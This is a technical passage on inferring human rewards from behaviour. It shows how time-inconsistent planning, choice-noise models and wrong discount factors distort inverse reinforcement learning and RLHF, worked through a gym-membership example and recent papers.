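A recent proposal varies β from one choice to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a reward to these choices by softmax with a single β. Horter and colleagues have another language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias lies behind each choice, and then set

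$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here k is a steepness parameter (not the discounting constant) and θ is a threshold. The larger test used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.2 got a β of almost 1 and a choice with D = 0.6 got a β of about 0.002.

That test used around 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers created four preference labels, three of which favoured the biased answer. A model trained on these labels with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time. With β varying, this rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. Because the labels came from a rule rather than from people, the test shows that the method can withstand heavy bias of a known kind.

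A smaller test, on 205 questions, is directly relevant to the idea of a separate temperature for each state. When the researchers set β by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of the person's answer, the trained model was correct 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1. When β depended on the chosen answer instead, accuracy rose to 54.6%. The improvement came from the judge's opinion about which answer was biased.

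The method therefore depends on a judge that can recognise the bias. On the larger set, the biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy each improved by over 80 percentage points, while four that it detected at about chance improved by at most one point.

Since β stays between 0 and 1, a biased choice can count for less but never as evidence for the opposite choice. With three biased labels for each correct one, the fitted reward ranks the correct answer higher only if β for the correct label is more than three times as large as for the biased ones. If everyone chooses the biased answer, there are no correct labels to give more weight to, and the method can at best learn nothing.

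In the gym example, a judge could mark each visit without exercise as giving in to temptation. The visits with exercise would then dominate, and the reward would favour exercise. But the judge would already have to know that the member was tempted rather than simply preferring to be at home. Horter and colleagues also deal with single comparisons, so their method does not model what a person expects to do later.

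### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues put the change of preference into the planning model itself. They add a variable d, the delay between the present and the moment the person is thinking about. With β for their noise parameter, the rule is

$$C(a \mid s, d) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,EU(s,d,a)\big)$$

$$EU(s,d,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU(s',\,d+1,\,a')\big]$$

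U is the undiscounted reward, C gives the probability of each action, and the expectation is over the next state s' and the next action a'. The two types of planner differ only in the distribution from which they draw a'. The naive planner uses C(· | s', d + 1), which ranks later options as the planner ranks them today. The sophisticated planner uses C(· | s', 0), the rule it will actually follow at s'. Both set d to 0 when they act.

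Unlike the noisy planners in Skalse and Abate's paper, the naive and sophisticated buyers here also allow for noise in their later choices. In the gym example with k = 1 and β = 1, the naive buyer expects to exercise 88% of the time, so they buy 68% of the time instead of 73%, which is still above the limit of 58%. The sophisticated buyer buys 39% of the time instead of 27%, because they correctly expect to lapse into exercising on 27% of visits, and today they want those lapses to happen.

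Evans and colleagues tested the model on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a place with a large immediate reward becomes tempting at close range. In one scene, Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which leads past a donut store, and she stops there for a donut. A consistent planner who preferred donuts would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the start, and one who preferred the café would have kept walking. Either would take Alice's route only by mistake.

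Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut store, because she foresees that she would go in. A naive planner would see no reason for the detour, since they would expect to walk past the store.

The researchers then used the model to infer Alice's rewards, noise level, discount constant and planner type from her route, considering a range of possibilities for each. They inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she headed there, but not by enough to resist the donut when she got close to it.

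Evans and colleagues' most telling test combined three episodes in which the same person chose the donut store twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café trip. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. The probability rose further when they gave heavy noise a lower prior probability. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts. It had to treat the café trip as noise, so its predictions of future choices were vague.

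Of 50 participants who saw the three episodes, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and give a margin of 7 points, but 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of this size. A 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide and would easily include an even split. Still, most participants would have said donuts if they had simply counted meals.

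In another experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence that the person liked the café. They then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Participants without that evidence more often mentioned a false belief or an ordinary preference, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer donut store was open or liking the other branch better. A single odd route is weak evidence of time inconsistency, but it is stronger evidence when the watcher already knows what the person likes and what they know.

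### Noise in the forecast

Noise can produce what looks like time inconsistency if it affects what people foresee rather than what they choose. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a person who doesn't discount the future but foresees it imprecisely.

When this person imagines a reward u that is t steps away, they get a signal equal to u plus a random error. The variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, as σ²t. They also know from experience that rewards of this kind are spread around an average of 0 with variance σ_u². A sensible person trusts a blurred signal less than a sharp one, and Bayes' rule says by how much. The best estimate is the signal multiplied by

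$$D(t) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma^2 t} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

The errors average out, so the average estimate is u/(1 + αt). This is hyperbolic discounting with α in place of k, even though the person cares as much about next year as about today.

With α = 1, the gym example works out as before. Before buying, this person on average sees the effort as 8 and the benefits as 10, and the membership looks worth 1. At the gym, they see the effort clearly as 16 and on average see the benefits as 15, so exercise looks worth −1 on average. Exercise is actually worth 14 to them at that point, because they don't discount.

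The exact hyperbola depends on the variance growing linearly, but Gabaix and Laibson show that the discount rate also falls with delay if the variance grows at a slowing rate. For the person to look like an exponential discounter, the variance would have to grow exponentially, an assumption they call "heroic". They also prove that a researcher who fits a standard model of discounting with choice noise to this person's decisions will recover D(t) as the discount function, even though the person has no preference for earlier rewards and would say so.

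Unlike random errors in choosing, random errors in forecasting change the person's ranking, because a person who allows for them shrinks their estimate of every distant reward towards the average. The ranking then shifts as the forecasts become more accurate. By the definition above, this isn't time inconsistency, because the person has new information. An observer who knows the true rewards can predict the reversal, but the person can't, because their forecast today is already their best guess of what they will think tomorrow.

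For the same reason, the person in Gabaix and Laibson's model never pays to restrict their later choices, and neither does a naive planner. The trainer can therefore identify a sophisticated planner but cannot tell the other two apart. Gabaix and Laibson point out that experiments usually find only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it, which is consistent with both their model and naive planning.

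Knowledge and practice provide a better test, because they should improve forecasts and make people more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when they faced the same delays in a foraging task. A fixed discount function would not explain that difference.

### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

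Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found in *Complexity and Time* that even the delay is unnecessary. They asked people to value amounts such as $50 paid in 12 months, and also to value $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% and paid immediately. The second question has a correct answer, $30.64, and involves no waiting, so impatience and temptation can't affect people's answers to it.

People answered both kinds of question in much the same way. They marked the amount down far too much for the first few steps and far too little for long series of steps. With real delays, the annual rate at which people appeared to discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. With shrinking, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 steps, which is 86% as much. Each of the 500 participants also tended to answer the two kinds of question similarly, with a correlation of 0.34.

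In a separate experiment, participants who were sure of their answers and gave the same answer when asked twice came close to constant discounting. Their discount rate fell only about a tenth as much as the other participants' did. Describing the amounts or dates with arithmetic puzzles made people's discounting more hyperbolic. Much of the hyperbolic curve in experiments with money appears to come from the difficulty of the calculations.

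This finding is also awkward for Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which noise comes from looking ahead in time. Enke and colleagues say such models would need reinterpreting to explain errors in a task with no delay.

But the gym example depends on a reversal between two fixed options as both come closer, not on the shape of a curve. Enke and colleagues compared choices between an immediate and a later payment with choices in which both payments were delayed by a further four or six months. People were more patient in the second case, by about 4 percentage points a year. In the shrinking task, the corresponding change made them look less patient, by a similar amount. The extra patience in the payment choices was also no greater among people who were unsure of their answers. Difficulty with the sums therefore doesn't explain this small but real preference for immediate rewards. The experiment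 asked about both cases at one time, so it doesn't show directly that people change their minds as the date approaches, but such a preference would make them do so.

An observer who sees a member usually buy and then usually go home can rule out consistent preferences with choice noise, provided that buying has a known cost and β is the same for both choices. The member may have time-inconsistent preferences, so that the benefits seem small when the effort is close. Or the member may never have had a clear idea of how large the benefits are, in which case showing them what regular exercise would do for them should be enough to get them to stay.

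## Where does the inconsistency go when the model is fitted anyway?

The naive gym member contradicts the maximum-entropy model only because the observer knows that a membership costs something. An IRL algorithm usually isn't given this information, so it can match the member's behavior exactly by putting the inconsistency into the reward function and inferring that the member likes paying.

### A reward for every policy

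For a soft-optimal policy, (1/β) log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and moving the reward to one side gives

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this formula also works in reverse. For any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, and any function V of the state, the formula gives the one reward function for which that policy is soft-optimal and V is the soft value.

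Substitution shows why. With this R, βQ(s,a) equals log π(a|s) + βV(s), so

$$\sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a)) = \exp(\beta V(s))\sum_a\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(\beta V(s))$$

V therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and the softmax rule returns the policy we started with. If the problem has a last step, the same argument works backward from that step, even when γ = 1.

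Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values of V, which the modeller can choose freely. The earlier reward, log π, is the case where V is zero everywhere.

The formula does not depend on where the policy came from. A naive planner, a sophisticated planner and a person who picks actions by rolling dice are all exactly soft-optimal for some reward, so a good fit is no evidence that the model describes the person.

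The same is true of models that include time inconsistency. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated planners with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the weight of every future reward by an extra present-bias factor. A factor of 1 means no bias, and smaller factors mean more bias. If an analyst sets the reward for one action to 0 in every state, then for any present-bias factor and any discount factor, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the choices perfectly. Two analysts who assume very different present-bias factors can therefore both fit the same choices, but they will report different rewards.

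Cao and colleagues also showed that a good fit is weak evidence that the fitted reward is correct, even when the model is right. They generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions and gave a fitting program the exact policy of a soft-optimal demonstrator. From six random starting points, the program found incorrect rewards whose policies differed from the true one by only on the order of 0.0001.

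### What the model infers about the naive member

Recall that the naive member buys with probability 0.73 and exercises on 27% of visits. Suppose the observer uses β = 1 and γ = 1 and takes going home to be worth 0. At the gym, the formula for going home is

$$0 = \log 0.73 + V(\text{gym}), \qquad \text{so } V(\text{gym}) = 0.31$$

Exercise, together with its later benefits, is then worth log 0.27 + 0.31 = −1. Before the purchase, going home has probability 0.27, so V(start) = −log 0.27 = 1.31. This gives the reward for buying:

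$$R(\text{buy}) = \log 0.73 + 1.31 - 0.31 = 0.69$$

The true rewards are −1 for buying and −16 + 30 = 14 for exercising, including its benefits. The model reproduces both choice frequencies exactly, but it infers a positive reward for buying and a small negative reward for exercising. Changing β would rescale both inferred rewards without changing their signs.

Each error equals the gap between two continuation values. If W is what the person really expects to gain after an action, then

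$$R_{\text{inferred}} = R_{\text{true}} + W - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

When buying, the member counts the later effort as 8 and the benefits as 10, so W is 2. In the soft model, being at the gym is worth only 0.31, because the model accounts for how rarely the member exercises. The reward for buying must make up the difference of 1.69, so it rises from −1 to 0.69. At the gym, the member counts the benefits as 15, while a model with γ = 1 would count them as 30. The inferred worth of exercise is therefore 15 too low.

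Rawat and Rust warn that fixing the reward of one action in each state is "far from innocuous", since a wrong value makes the other rewards wrong while the fit stays perfect. Here the fixed value is right, because going home is worth 0. The observer also has the right β, and is wrong only about how the member plans.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees on how closely a finite record of behaviour can recover one chosen reward from among those that fit. If the behavioural model is wrong, that reward can be wrong too, and collecting more data would only make the estimate of it more precise.

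### Using the reward somewhere else

The errors in the inferred reward show up when the options change. Suppose the member can now buy a membership to a gym they know has closed, or to one that requires every buyer to exercise. In both cases only one action remains after the purchase, so there is no entropy term.

| Membership on offer | Worth of buying under the inferred reward | Predicted chance of buying | Naive member's real chance |
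|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gym | 0.69 + 0.31 = 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Closed gym | 0.69 | 67% | 27% |
| Gym that enforces attendance | 0.69 − 1 = −0.31 | 42% | 73% |

The real member sees the closed gym as a waste of 1 and values enforced attendance at 1, the same as an ordinary membership. Both of the model's new predictions are on the wrong side of 50%.

An assistant that maximises the inferred reward would do even worse. It would always follow the member's most wasteful pattern of behaviour, buying the membership and then keeping the member at home, because that gives a total reward of 0.69, whereas exercise would lower the total to −0.31.

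Being cautious about the reward doesn't help either. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set of all rewards consistent with the data. They point out that most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They instead choose the course of action whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest.

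If the observer no longer fixes the reward for going home, many rewards fit the naive member's behaviour. They differ by potential shaping, which at γ = 1 changes the total for buying and then going home by the same amount as the total for going home at once. Under every reward in the set, buying the useless membership is therefore worth 0.69 more than going home at once. A cautious assistant would buy it and calculate a worst-case loss of zero, but the member would lose 1. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the set contains the true reward, but here the wrong behavioural model has excluded it.

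### A bias that leaves no trace

The reward inferred for the naive member implies that they enjoy paying, which is strange enough that an observer could notice something is wrong. The sophisticated member buys 27% of the time and exercises on 27% of visits, and the reward inferred from those choices doesn't look strange.

Suppose the observer knows that buying costs 1 and has to find β and the worth x of exercise, with γ = 1. The choices at the gym require βx = −1 and give the gym a soft value of 0.31/β. The purchases require

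$$\beta\left(-1 + \frac{0.31}{\beta}\right) = -1$$

so β = 1.31 and x = −0.76. The model now fits exactly with the right price, and neither number looks odd. If the observer set half of the record aside and tried to predict it from the other half, the predictions would succeed.

The model predicts that the member will buy a membership at the closed gym 21% of the time. The real figure is 27%, so the observer would need a couple of hundred offers to notice the difference. When the gym enforces attendance, the model's value for the membership is −1 − 0.76 = −1.76, and it predicts a purchase 9% of the time. The sophisticated member actually buys it 73% of the time, as often as the membership with the trainer, so half a dozen such offers would usually be enough to reject the model.

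Abbring and colleagues reached a similar view with a different approach. They tried to measure present bias using circumstances that change a person's prospects without changing the present payoff. In their simulations, this gave a good estimate of the present-bias factor multiplied by the discount factor, but poor estimates of each factor separately. They attribute the poor estimates to the method's failure to capture preference reversals, and suggest looking instead at whether people will restrict their own future choices.

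### When one reward has to fit several settings

The exact fit depends on giving the reward enough freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that observing soft-optimal behaviour in a second setting can remove that freedom. If the two settings share a reward function and differ enough in their discount factors or transition probabilities, then either one reward fits both, unique up to an added constant, or none does. In their random problem, adding a second demonstrator's policy, with the same rewards but a γ of 0.25 instead of 0.95, let the program recover the true rewards up to a constant.

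The case where no reward fits is a useful test of the model. The naive member's records from an ordinary gym and a closed one are enough to produce it. Paying and then going home must be better than going home at once to fit the first record, but worse to fit the second. No reward function can meet both conditions, whatever β is and even if the observer leaves the reward for going home open.

Researchers often create the same kind of conflict without a special experiment, because they usually model reward as a weighted sum of features, with the same weights everywhere, instead of giving every state and action its own reward. Even requiring rewards to depend only on the state is a strong restriction. Cao and colleagues showed that an exact fit then requires solving a system with more equations than unknowns, which usually has no solution for an arbitrary policy.

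Maximum likelihood returns an answer even when no exact fit exists. Cao and colleagues note, for a related model, that maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over real behaviour, of the log of the ratio between its true probability and the probability the model gives it. The method therefore finds the model whose predicted behaviour is closest to the real behaviour by this measure, but that model's rewards can still be far from the true ones.

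Suppose a researcher records equal numbers of naive people offered each of the three memberships, and fits one weight for paying and one for exercise. With γ = 1 and going home worth 0, the best fit is:

| Choice | Naive people | Best soft fit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an ordinary membership | 73% | 69% |
| Exercising with an ordinary membership | 27% | 55% |
| Buying a membership of a closed gym | 27% | 50% |
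| Buying a membership with enforced attendance | 73% | 55% |

The researcher can detect this failure without much data. With ten people in each setting, a typical record is about 20 times less probable under this fit than under the naive model, and with thirty in each, it is about 9,000 times less probable.

Most of the predictions have moved towards 50%, as they would with a low β. The likelihood determines only the product of β and each reward, which is −0.017 for paying and 0.21 for exercise. If the researcher knows that the price is 1, the fitted β is 0.017, although the people in the record chose with a β of 1.

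A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose a model says that one option is better than another by 1 in two settings, and people take it 73% of the time in one and 27% in the other. Any positive β worsens the fit to the second setting by more than it improves the fit to the first. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which predicts a coin toss, even though people in both settings had clear preferences. A researcher who reads β as a measure of care would conclude that these people hardly think about their choices.

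Dividing the two products in the gym fit gives exercise a value of about 12, which is close to the true 14 only by luck. With a hundred people in each setting, the sampling error in the weight on paying would be about nine times the weight, so the quotient could be almost anything. A wrong model can also raise β. Fitting the sophisticated member's record from a single gym raised it from 1 to 1.31.

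### Signs to look for in data

A researcher who suspects that a fitted reward has absorbed a planning error can look for several things:

- The reward for something has an implausible sign, such as a benefit from paying.
- Separate fits to different settings give different rewards for the same thing.
- With shared features, the prediction errors all go one way. In the pooled gym fit, people sign up for ordinary memberships more often than the model predicts and use them about half as often.
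- The fitted β drops sharply when the researcher combines settings that each looked orderly on their own.
- People usually choose a smaller set of options over a larger one that contains it, at the same price. A soft-optimal person does this less than half the time.

All of these are evidence against the model, but they don't prove the person is time-inconsistent. A missing feature or a false belief could produce any of the first four. Someone who expects to make mistakes, and gains nothing from them, could also prefer the smaller set.

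Waiting until a deadline is not a reliable sign of time inconsistency. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) studied people who have to finish a task by a certain day, when the burden or benefit of doing it varies at random from day to day. A consistent person may wait for a better day. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances remain, so the person becomes more likely to act.

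They proved that if the daily chance of finishing never falls before the deadline, some distribution of payoffs makes the record fit a time-consistent person exactly. For any other degree of present bias, another distribution fits just as well, provided the person is fully naive or fully sophisticated. The unseen payoffs absorb the inconsistency, much as the reward for buying did at the gym.

The error can also run in the opposite direction, making a consistent person look present-biased. Heidhues and Strack simulated a consistent person whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution, then estimated the present-bias factor assuming other common distributions. The estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, although the true factor was 1, and some of these wrong models fitted almost perfectly. One assumed an extreme-value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel shocks behind softmax choice.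 Asking what the person would pay to keep the task open gave better evidence, but in their example the analyst could learn almost nothing about the bias from five days of answers. With twenty days of answers and a known discount factor, the analyst could estimate the bias precisely.

In their model, even a sophisticated person with present bias never wants an earlier deadline, as long as payoffs follow the same distribution every day. Someone who turns down a commitment may therefore still be time-inconsistent, though a member who signs up for enforced attendance gives good evidence against the soft model.

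## How much does the choice of noise model change the inferred reward?

The naive gym member buys a membership 73% of the time and exercises on 27% of visits. The soft model fits this record with an inferred reward of 0.69 for buying a membership, which really costs 1. The hard and average values give different inferred rewards from the same record.

Suppose that β = 1, γ = 1 and going home is worth 0. Under all three models, exercise is then worth −1 at the gym and buying is worth 1 in total, because the natural log of 73/27 is about 1. The models differ only in how much of that 1 comes from being at the gym, and the rest is the reward for buying.

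| Continuation value | Worth of being at the gym | Reward for buying | Chance of buying, closed gym | Chance of buying, enforced attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.31 | 0.69 | 67% | 42% |
| Hard | 0 | 1.00 | 73% | 50% |
| Average | −0.27 | 1.27 | 78% | 57% |
| The real naive member | 2 | −1 | 27% | 73% |

The choice of model changes the inferred reward by up to 0.58, but even the closest model's estimate is off from the true reward by 1.69. Using the average value gives the largest error, although it treats the member's lapses most realistically. The naive member buys because they expect to exercise. If a model assumes that they foresee their lapses and gain nothing from them, the inferred reward has to account for even more of the purchase.

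### Ten routes and one

Different noise models can also lead to very different inferred rewards for a perfectly consistent person. Suppose a driver can take one road to a junction with ten equally good routes to the office, or another road to a single route that is just as good. The driver plans with the hard value, so the two roads are worth the same and the driver takes each half the time.

Under the soft model at β = 1, the junction's value is higher than the single route's by log 10, or about 2.30, because the junction offers ten equally good routes. The driver shows no preference for the junction, so a watcher who fits this model has to infer a penalty of 2.30 on the road that leads there. A watcher who uses the average value infers no penalty, because the average of ten equal values is that same value.

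This error can reverse the inferred preference. If the road to the junction were better by 1, the driver would take it 73% of the time, but the watcher would infer that it was worse by 1.30. A navigation system that maximised the inferred reward would send the driver down the road they like less. As in the gym example, potential shaping can't remove the error.

A watcher who uses the hard model makes the opposite mistake with a soft-optimal driver. When all the routes are equally good, this driver takes the road to the junction ten times as often as the other road, and the watcher infers a preference of 2.30 for it. With n equal routes, the error is (log n)/β in both cases. In the gym, where each state has only two options, the entropy term is at most 0.69 at β = 1, but road maps and robot arms have far more options.

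### Which mistakes keep the ranking right?

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes in a behavioural model are harmless when the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. They used two standards for harmlessness. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

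The model that applies softmax to hard values does well by the weaker standard. Even if the demonstrator's noise doesn't follow the softmax rule, the model gets the optimal policies right as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and, in every state, takes the optimal action most often.

For example, suppose a member with the original gym rewards and γ = 0.9 picks the worse action 10% of the time, however much is at stake. A watcher who assumes β = 0.2 infers that exercising and buying are each worth 11. The optimal policy is still, correctly, to buy and then exercise. But the inferred reward for buying is 11 − 0.9 × 11 = 1.1, when the true reward is −1. An assistant with this reward would give good advice about the ordinary gym but would buy a membership at a closed one. Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies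 after the transition function changes, even if the model is correct.

The naive member usually buys, then usually goes home from the gym without exercising. Under exponential discounting, one of these choices is a mistake whatever the discount factor, so the member always fails the condition. If γ is above 16/30 (about 0.53), exercising is optimal at the gym, so going home is a mistake. If γ is 16/30 or lower, buying is a mistake because exercising gains nothing and the price is wasted.

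Few mistakes meet the stricter standard. The hard-value model ranks all policies correctly only if its one error is in β, and the maximum-entropy model does so only if its one error is in the weight on entropy, 1/β. The maximum-entropy model can therefore rank policies wrongly if the demonstrator plans with hard values, as in the example of the driver at the junction. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the mistakes that the maximum-entropy model tolerates under the weaker standard, but they placed its robustness between that of the hard-value model and that of the assumption of perfect choice, which tolerates no mistakes.

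A wrong β is harmless in these theorems as long as the watcher leaves the scale of the rewards free, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. Suppose a soft-optimal member has the original rewards and β = 0.2, but the watcher assumes β = 1. The watcher then infers rewards a fifth of their true size, with a price of 0.2 and a value of 2.2 for exercise, and the ranking of policies is unchanged. If the watcher instead fixes the price at 1, no value for exercise fits both the purchases and the visits.

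### A slightly wrong discount factor

Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor γ by either standard. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a small error in γ is not guaranteed to lead to a similar ranking of policies, as they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

Suppose a member with the original gym rewards has a γ of 0.91, while the watcher assumes 0.9. A second member also has a γ of 0.91 but finds joining worse by 910 and being at the gym better by 1,000, whatever they do there. These differences cancel because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so the two members behave identically. At the watcher's γ, however, the 1,000 is worth only 900 before the purchase, so buying is worth 8.9 to the first member and −1.1 to the second. The watcher infers the same reward from their identical behavior, so the inference must be wrong about at least one of them.

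Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured such errors on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare two rewards, they first remove every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, such as potential shaping. They then scale both rewards to the same length and take half the straight-line distance between them:

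$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\big\rVert$$

Here s(R) is the standardised reward. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, where the two rankings are largely unrelated. The distance also bounds how much a person can lose if a machine optimises one reward instead of the other.

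Their theorem states that if the assumed γ differs from the real one by any amount, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. It holds for every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including perfect choice, hard-value softmax and maximum entropy. It requires only that actions in the environment sometimes affect what happens next.

The gym example shows where the 0.5 comes from. We can increase the second member's two numbers until they dominate the watcher's ranking of policies. We can also reverse their signs to create a third member, who gains from joining and loses at the gym. All three members behave identically, but under the watcher's γ, the second and third have almost opposite rankings, with a distance near 1. Any reward the watcher infers is therefore about 0.5 or more from one of them. A reward picked at random would typically be about 0.5 away too.

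### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

No real person would have a reward of −910 for joining a gym and 1,000 for being there. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of strange rewards is enough to break their guarantee, even if most rewards cause no problem. They suggest that an observer may be able to avoid the problem by considering only some kinds of reward, if the true reward is one of them.

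This works well in the gym example. If going home is worth 0 in both states, the second and third members cannot exist, because their extra rewards apply even when they go home. For a soft-optimal member with β = 0.2, γ = 0.9 and a price of 1, a watcher who assumes γ = 0.91 infers a price of 1.12, and one who assumes γ = 0.99 infers 2.04. The error now grows gradually with the mistake in γ.

The objection is therefore good when the watcher has a reliable fact about every state. But the watcher cannot confirm such a fact from the behaviour, and there may be no comparable fact for a large neural-network reward. The theorem is best read as a warning that the accuracy of the inferred reward depends heavily on what the watcher assumes about the reward's form.

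Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, came to a more hopeful conclusion by making assumptions of this kind. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and bound the average squared error in the inferred list:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

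The right side of the bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy π* and the policy π̃ that the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. If only the discount factor γ is wrong, this divergence is at most proportional to the error in γ. Under the paper's assumptions, a small error in γ can therefore cause only a limited error in the inferred reward.

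The bound requires that only one reward fit the data best, which rules out pairs like the first two gym members. It also requires the log-probability of every action to curve downward by at least an amount set by c as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

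Skalse and Abate criticise both assumptions and the use of straight-line distance between unstandardised reward functions. Doubling a reward function moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

The bound on the divergence is also very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 4.4. A model that far off would typically give the person's actions about one eighty-fifth of their real probability. The result is a reason to expect better models to help, but it is of little use for judging how accurate a particular inference is.

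Hong and colleagues show that, without the condition on curvature, a person choosing among continuous actions can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still cause a squared error of more than half the largest possible. Their proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record, making each one the most likely action without making nearby actions more likely. Human biases are unlikely to work this way.

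Skalse and Abate have a similar result for the standard models, in which an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. At β = 1, a member who values exercise at 0.01 exercises on 50.25% of visits, and one who values it at −0.01 exercises on 49.75%. A watcher would need roughly 40,000 visits to tell them apart. But their scale doesn't account for the size of the rewards, so confusing these two members counts as the largest possible error, even though acting on the mistake would lose each of them only 0.01 per visit.

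*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss from using an inferred reward in new environments. The learner chooses the environments in which a soft-optimal expert demonstrates a task, and the paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. After n rounds, the loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n. If the model of the expert is wrong, for instance because the assumed β is wrong, the bound gains an extra error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

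This is reassuring for an expert who is close to soft-optimal, but not for the naive member. With their true rewards, β = 1 and γ = 1, the best attainable sum of reward and entropy is 13, and the naive member gets about 3, a shortfall of about 10. If we measure suboptimality by this shortfall, the extra error is proportional to it and doesn't shrink with more demonstrations.

### When watching is worse than guessing

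Simulations can show how often these problems arise, because the researcher knows the true reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. The reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible rewards. The simulated people had biases such as optimism about chance events, an exaggerated sense of control, or too little concern for later rewards.

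For each simulated person, a program applied Bayes' rule to 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour to calculate the probability of each of 64 candidate rewards. Its score was minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward, so lower was better. A program that ignored the behaviour and gave every candidate the same probability would score log 64, or 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that wrongly treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. In the gym example, suppose a watcher thinks exercise is equally likely to be worth 14 to the naive member, the true value at γ = 1, or −1. The watcher uses softmax with β = 1 and sees the member go home once. Under this model, the member would go home on fewer than one in a million visits if exercise were worth 14, and on 73% of visits if it were worth −1. The watcher's probability that exercise is worth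 14 therefore falls from one half to about one in 900,000. Because this is the last choice in the problem, the error is the same under the soft, hard and average models.

With a correct model of the bias, however, the program often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. This happened at one or more strengths of every type of bias except one concerning gains and losses. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism gave the best results. Chan and colleagues explain how bias can help with the example of a driver merging into traffic. A rational driver makes the same manoeuvre whether or not they care much about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, so their behaviour reveals the preference.

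A program given the type of bias but not its exact strength still outperformed one based on noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues' noisily rational planner uses the average value, so the size of the improvement might differ for the maximum-entropy model.

Hong and colleagues' experiments look more favourable to the standard models. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The program inferred the goal's value from the behaviour of simulated people who underestimated this risk or discounted later rewards too heavily. The error in the inferred value rose gradually as their behaviour diverged from the model.

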